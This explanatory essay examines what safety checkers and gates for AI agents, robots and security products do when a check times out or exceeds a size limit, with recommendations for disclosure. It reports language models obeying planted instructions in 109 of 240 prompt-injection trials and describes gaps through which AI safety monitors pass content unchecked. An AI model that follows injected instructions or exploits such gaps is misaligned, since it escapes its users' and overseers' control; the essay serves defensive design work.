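A refusal can be dangerous if it comes when an agent is partway through a task. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem for robots whose plans come from a language model. The user approves and digitally signs a "mission" that lists the allowed actions, objects, places and times. One gate checks every planned action against the mission, and a separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

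If a signature is invalid, the information about the robot's state is out of date, or the gate's software reports an error, the gate refuses the action and gives a reason. But a separate policy can still allow a few emergency actions, such as stopping, easing off dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling for a person. Stopping may not be enough, because a robot arm that is pressing on somebody's hand would keep pressing if it froze.

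Each emergency action needs narrow conditions, or it becomes a loophole. In an early test, a robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition, so the gate accepted a return the user had not intended. After the team added the condition, the gate refused the same action. Without such conditions, anyone who could fake an emergency could keep a robot from ever finishing its work.

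Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two language models by planting instructions, such as a printed notice giving a new destination. The models followed the planted instruction in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions. The gate was working throughout these trials, so they don't show how well the emergency actions would perform if the gate failed.

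Software agents can need emergency actions too. Suppose an agent has rented 50 cloud servers at $2 an hour each, and its classifier fails before the agent can shut them down. Every hour of waiting costs $100. In Claude Code, narrow rules that allow a specific command apply before the classifier runs, so the user could approve the shutdown command in advance. She would have to choose the command carefully, because the agent could also run it when nothing was wrong.

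*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. Son built the gateway into the kernel of an experimental operating system so that an agent can't skip the check by changing its own software. One step uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. If that model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call by every agent until the model recovers. The protection is incomplete because six system calls that reach files, networks or other resources don't yet go through the gateway.

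When agents share a checker, one failure stops them all, and even normal use can cause long waits. The model handles one call at a time and takes about 358 milliseconds for each. If ten agents always have a call waiting, each gets an answer about every 3.6 seconds. Under Copilot Studio's one-second limit, the third call in the queue would time out and, by default, run unchecked.

Son's gateway is much more permissive when the model does answer. It blocks a call at this step only if the model rates it dangerous with more than 90% confidence. Between 70% and 90%, it logs a warning and lets the call through. If these figures were true probabilities, the 90% threshold would make sense only if a false block were nine times as bad as a miss. That is hard to reconcile with the gateway denying every call when the model gives no answer. But the confidence figures are probably too high, since nine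 of the 39 calls that the whole gateway blocked in Son's main test were harmless.

A refusal does less harm when something reliable can take over. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested this in a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into purer parts. Every five minutes a language model proposes new purity targets, while conventional controllers operate the equipment. Before accepting a proposal, a gate copies the state of the plant, simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine safety limits. If the simulation breaks a limit or fails to finish, the gate keeps the last targets it accepted.

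The column therefore keeps running on its last known good target, and the model can propose another. This works because a target that was acceptable five minutes ago is usually still acceptable. But most commands from a software agent, such as one to create a new document, have no earlier version to fall back on.

Even here, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions in one set of 250 simulated runs happened because the plant's normal target lay exactly on a safety limit, rather than because of errors in the model's output. The gate also rejected some starting states because of tiny rounding errors, until Rosenthal added a tolerance of one millionth. But it corrected 318 harmful proposals, so removing it would have been a mistake. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the targets, the safety limits and the gate's rule together.

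## What users are told, and who chooses the default

People who rely on a gate know only what its supplier tells them about what happens when a check doesn't finish. A supplier can describe the limit in its documentation, report each time the checker reaches it, and let the customer choose what happens next. Many suppliers do only some of this. For example, Forcepoint's *Scan size limit* gives a default of 10 MB for the company's security software and explains that "analysis stops when the threshold is reached". An administrator who reads this knows the limit, but not whether a 14 MB file is then let through or how many such files arrived last week.

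### Notices for people

Google Drive warns people before they download a file it couldn't scan. Google says the scanning limit is 100 MB and advises people to "use caution" if the scan failed. In *Is there a way to scan a large Google Drive PDF file*, a thread on Apple's support forum, a user describes sending people a link to a large PDF. Drive warned the recipients that it couldn't scan the file, and they had to click "Download anyway" to get it.

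This is better than ClamAV's default "OK", because the recipients learn there is no verdict. But they still don't know what to do when they are advised to use caution. The sender looked for a way to scan the file before downloading it, and found one for Windows but nothing reliable for a Mac. A link to a scanner that accepts larger files would have helped more.

GCC, a free compiler, warns programmers that its analyzer stopped early only if they turn that warning on. The analyzer, `-fanalyzer`, follows paths through a C program to look for mistakes, such as using memory that the program has already released. If the code is too complicated, the analysis by default "silently stops" at an internal limit, according to GCC's *Options That Control Static Analysis*. A separate option, `-Wanalyzer-too-complex`, produces a warning when this happens. `-fanalyzer` enables more than 50 other warnings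 but not this one, so a programmer who sees no warnings can't tell whether the analyzer explored the whole program.

GCC's developers describe the analyzer as "neither sound nor complete", so they never promised that a program without warnings is correct. They may also have wanted to spare programmers a long list of warnings about code that nobody intends to simplify. One line at the end of the output, such as "18 of 430 functions not fully explored", would avoid that list and still show programmers that the result is partial.

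### Fields for programs

Often a checker's answer goes to another program, and then a notice that some input went unchecked is useful only if it is in a field that the program reads. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which screens text going into and out of AI models, reports how much text it checked. Its response includes a `guardrailCoverage` field containing `textCharacters`, which has two numbers, `guarded` and `total` (AWS, *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, 2026). If `guarded` is 9,000 and `total` is 12,000, the application can tell that the service did not check 3,000 characters.

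AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* gives the number of characters checked and the total, but doesn't identify the unchecked characters or explain why the service left them out. The cause may be harmless, since in some kinds of request developers tag the parts of the text they want the service to check.

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks report a limit more clearly. They translate an AI model's answer into logic and test it against a company's rules, for instance on who qualifies for parental leave. The possible findings include `tooComplex` as well as `valid` and `invalid`. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a very long answer with hundreds of connected claims about benefits, vacations and insurance. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says exponents and irrational numbers can also be too complex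 to check.

The checks never block anything themselves, so the application has to act on the finding. For a `tooComplex` finding, AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends breaking the text into smaller parts or telling the user that the application could not verify the answer. However, AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks `tooComplex` as worse than `invalid`, so a request that produced both would get a combined result of `tooComplex`. The application might then tell the user that it could not verify the answer, even though the checker had shown that part of it was wrong.

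A developer can also skip these checks by accident. Some kinds of request require her to tag the text for checking. If she forgets, the request succeeds without an error, and the only sign is a 0 in the `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits` field. AWS warns that a request can "silently go unvalidated" and tells developers to confirm that the number is above zero. Returning an error would be safer, because a developer who forgot the tags may well forget to look at the number.

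Google's Model Armor also screens text for AI applications, and each filter has its own limit. According to Google Cloud, the prompt injection filter handles 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the sensitive data filter handles 130,000. If an application submits a 50,000-token document, the prompt injection filter returns `MATCH_FOUND` if it finds an attack and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` if it finds none. If it found no attack in a document within its limit, it would return `NO_MATCH_FOUND`.

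The overall result doesn't distinguish a skipped filter from one that found nothing. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* allows the overall field, `filterMatchState`, only two values, and defines `NO_MATCH_FOUND` as meaning that the "input passed all filters". If no other filter finds anything in the 50,000-token document, the overall result is presumably `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. The skip would show only in the filter's own entry and in another field, `invocationResult`, which would be `PARTIAL`. An application that reads only `filterMatchState` would treat the document as fully checked.

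Developers can also set `ignorePartialInvocationFailures`, which makes Model Armor ignore cases where some filters failed or didn't run. The sample command in Google Cloud's *Get started with Apigee Model Armor policies* turns this setting on, so a developer who copies the command may enable it without having thought about it.

LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models from many companies, can give a much more useful message when it uses the same service. Model Armor skips files larger than 4 MB, but if an administrator has set LiteLLM to fail closed, LiteLLM blocks those files and returns an error with the reason. The example error in LiteLLM's *Model Armor* includes the size of the attachment (5,242,880 bytes) and the limit (4,194,304 bytes), so the sender knows how much to cut.

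### Settings that make the customer decide

AWS WAF, Amazon's web application firewall, lets customers choose how it handles requests that exceed its inspection limits. According to AWS, it inspects only the first 8 KB of a request's body for some services, and between 16 and 64 KB for others. It also inspects at most the first 200 headers, the lines of information that come before the body. When the firewall allows a request, the application receives all of it, including the unchecked part.

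The customer chooses among three responses for each rule that inspects a limited part of the request. AWS gives the example of a 9,000-byte request and a rule that looks for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. With `CONTINUE`, the firewall checks the first 8,192 bytes and ignores the other 808. With `MATCH`, it treats the request as an attack whatever it contains. With `NO_MATCH`, it treats the request as free of this attack and goes on to the next rule.

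`MATCH` fails closed only if the rule blocks the requests it matches, so customers who take it to mean "block" can be wrong. Some rules admit requests that contain a certain header and leave the firewall to block everything else. Under such a rule, `MATCH` would admit every request with oversized headers, so AWS recommends `NO_MATCH`.

Customers who set up a rule in AWS's web console must pick one of the three options. Those who use code can leave the field out, and the firewall then uses `CONTINUE`, according to AWS's *Body*. This default is a form of silent truncation, although AWS documents it clearly.

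Making customers choose is only useful if they understand the choices. In *Oversize handling WAF*, a thread on AWS's forum, AWS had emailed a customer to ask for these settings before 1 October 2022. He wanted to inspect the first 8 KB and ignore the rest, but could not tell from the documentation that "Continue" did this. An answer in another thread, *fix waf body size rules in my aws accounts*, suggests first counting requests above 8 KB without blocking them, then blocking them for applications that never receive legitimate requests that large.

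Proofpoint sells software that stops employees from copying or moving confidential files to places they shouldn't. Proofpoint's *Content Scanning Thresholds* lists a default limit of 30 MB per file and three minutes each for extracting and analyzing the text. An administrator can raise the size limit to 1,000 MB. If a file is too big, the administrator can have the software block the copy, ask the employee for a justification, or do whatever the rule for confidential files prescribes. An employee who selects a justification can then copy the file.

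Proofpoint has separate settings for encrypted files and for outages of its cloud service, and these also include an option to allow the action. An administrator can therefore let people keep working during an outage without exempting large files. This isn't possible with Broadcom's single policy for size and time limits.

When somebody prints a file above the threshold, the software blocks it regardless of the action chosen for oversized files. When somebody copies one, the software takes the chosen action but displays the notice written for the confidentiality rule. An employee might therefore read that she tried to copy confidential data when the software had not finished checking the file.

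### When the setting and the behavior differ

Customers of Check Point, a network security company, found that a setting to fail open didn't apply to large files. The company's Threat Emulation product runs files in an isolated environment to see whether they do anything harmful. *Threat Emulation fails to process large files (>100MB) and blocks them* (Check Point, 2025) reports that the product had a fixed limit of 100 MB, which archives often exceeded once it had unpacked them. When a file exceeded the limit, the product sent no reply, so the request timed out and the system blocked the file.

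Senders received the message "Virus detection was not performed due to communication problem", which would have led them to retry or check the network, though neither would have helped. Responses also varied between machines, with one allowing a file that another blocked.

NetApp's storage systems have the opposite fault. They release oversized files even when scanning is mandatory. In both cases, an administrator who relied on the setting would have been wrong about what happened to large files. She could have found out by testing each machine with a harmless file just above the limit and a small archive that unpacks to more than the limit.

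### What the rules require

OWASP's list and CWE-636 treat failing open as a weakness, but neither is binding. The binding rules mostly concern failures in general, and it is debatable whether a checker that stops at its limit has failed, since it is working as designed.

US federal agencies choose their security measures from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", requires an organization to list the failures it is concerned about and decide what state the system should end up in. SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", requires the organization to list failures and set a procedure for each. NIST's examples of steps include doing nothing and shutting down processes.

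An agency could comply with both SC-24 and SI-17 by listing "file too large to scan" as a failure and choosing to deliver the file with a warning. It could also leave scanner limits off its lists of failures. The two controls therefore cover checker limits only by interpretation, and neither requires failing closed.

NIST's control AC-4(8), on filtering the flow of information, comes closest to an express rule. After a "filter processing failure", the organization must block, strip, modify or quarantine the data rather than deliver it unchanged. A timeout plausibly counts as a processing failure, but skipping large files by design might not. NIST doesn't include AC-4(8) in any of its baselines, the standard sets of controls agencies start with, so it applies only where an agency has added it.

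The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to give software and connected devices sold in the EU a "secure by default configuration", with an exception for products made to order for a business. Somebody could argue that a scanner that passes large files unchecked is not secure by default. The manufacturer could answer that the Act also requires products to protect the availability of their essential functions, which for a mail system include delivering mail.

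The Act's rules on information are easier to apply. Manufacturers must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. A size limit that lets attackers get past a scanner seems to be one, though the Act doesn't mention scan limits. These rules apply from 11 December 2027 under the Act as adopted.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to describe the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent whose safety classifier can't check applications longer than 50 pages. The company would probably have to disclose this limit, because employers could not otherwise interpret the results correctly. Article 13 doesn't clearly require a notice each time an application exceeds the limit.

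Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their instructions to state their levels of accuracy, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Resilience "may include backup or fail-safe plans", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, so such plans are optional. The article doesn't specify whether a system should fail open or closed. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, tells companies to document a system's "accuracy, error rates and limits". This would cover a checker's limit, but it is the institute's interpretation.

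These articles do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An ordinary mail scanner would probably never be high-risk.

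### Should suppliers publish exact limits?

An attacker who reads that a scanner stops at 10 MB knows how much padding to add. If the supplier said only that "very large files may not be scanned", the attacker would have to guess, and might give up or send a file so large that the recipient becomes suspicious. Most customers never read the exact limit, so publishing it could help attackers more than users.

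But an attacker can usually find the limit by experiment. If it is between 1 MB and 1,024 MB, ten tests can locate it to within 1 MB, since each test halves the range. The attacker can run them on a purchased copy of the product. Security engineers have long argued against relying on secrets like this. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, "open design", is that a system's protection should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

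Keeping the limit secret is more effective for an online service that attackers can't buy or test without the operator noticing, especially if the operator changes the limit often. A company can also keep its own settings off its public website, even if the product's manual gives the default.

Customers who don't know that their firewall's limit is 8 KB can't block larger requests, test what happens to one slightly over the limit, or match the limit to their application's. Publishing the limit also does little harm if the system fails closed, because padding a file past the limit only gets it refused. AWS publishes its firewall's limit, explains what goes unchecked, and offers a ready-made set of rules that blocks larger request bodies. For products that anyone can buy, this is better than secrecy, which leaves customers unable to protect themselves and delays a determined attacker by perhaps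 a few hours.

### Who should set the default

Suppliers have a good claim to set the default because they know how their product fails, they see problems across thousands of customers, and many customers never change the setting. But they may have an incentive to fail open, because a customer whose mail stops may switch to a competitor, while few customers notice when a checker misses a threat.

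Customers know better than suppliers how each mistake would affect them. A newspaper waiting for photographs and a bank that receives few large files could reasonably choose opposite settings for the same scanner. However, the confusion over "Continue" suggests that some customers would choose badly or accept whatever comes first. Like suppliers, customers may also ignore harm to others.

In the earlier example, an infection costs a company $100,000 and a false block costs $10. If one oversized document in 20,000 is harmful, passing a document costs the company $5 on average, which is less than the cost of a false block, so the company prefers to fail open. If each infection also spreads to the company's clients and costs them $400,000, the average total cost of passing a document rises to $25, and failing closed would be better for the company and its clients combined. A regulator could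 correct this by requiring a closed default or by making the company pay for its clients' losses.

A single legal default would still be wrong for many customers, and regulators can't easily keep up with products that change every few weeks. A legal default is most justified where a missed problem could injure people or harm many outsiders, and where waiting is fairly safe. In other cases, a regulator could require suppliers to report incomplete checks and let customers choose how to respond. Regulators and customers could also use those reports to judge whether the defaults are sensible.

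Suppliers could make that choice harder to overlook by building the checker so that it won't start until the customer has made it, whether they configure it in code or in a console. Suppliers would need to describe each option by its effect, such as "deliver without a full scan", and recommend one. Existing customers would need time to adapt, because an update that required a new setting could stop their systems.

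### A disclosure for the 10 MB scanner

The supplier of a mail scanner with a 10 MB limit could use the three texts below. They assume the customer has chosen to hold oversized files. The log entry records both the administrator's choice and what the mail system did, so a mismatch like Check Point's would be visible.

In the manual:

> The scanner checks the first 10 MB of each file. If a file is larger, the scan is incomplete, and the scanner never reports the file as clean. Setup requires you to choose whether the mail system refuses such files, holds them, or delivers them with a warning. We recommend holding them. Delivering them is riskier because attackers can make a file larger to avoid a full scan. The scanner logs every incomplete scan.

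To the recipient:

> We are holding "catalogue.pdf" from your supplier because it is too large for a full scan. The scanner found no malware in the first 10 MB and did not check the last 4 MB. We don't know whether the file is safe. You can ask the sender for a copy under 10 MB, or ask the IT department to run a longer scan.

In the log:

> `verdict: none`
> `reason: size_limit`
> `bytes_checked: 10000000`
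> `bytes_total: 14000000`
> `malware_found_in_checked_part: no`
> `configured_action: hold`
> `actual_action: hold`
> `recipient_notified: yes`
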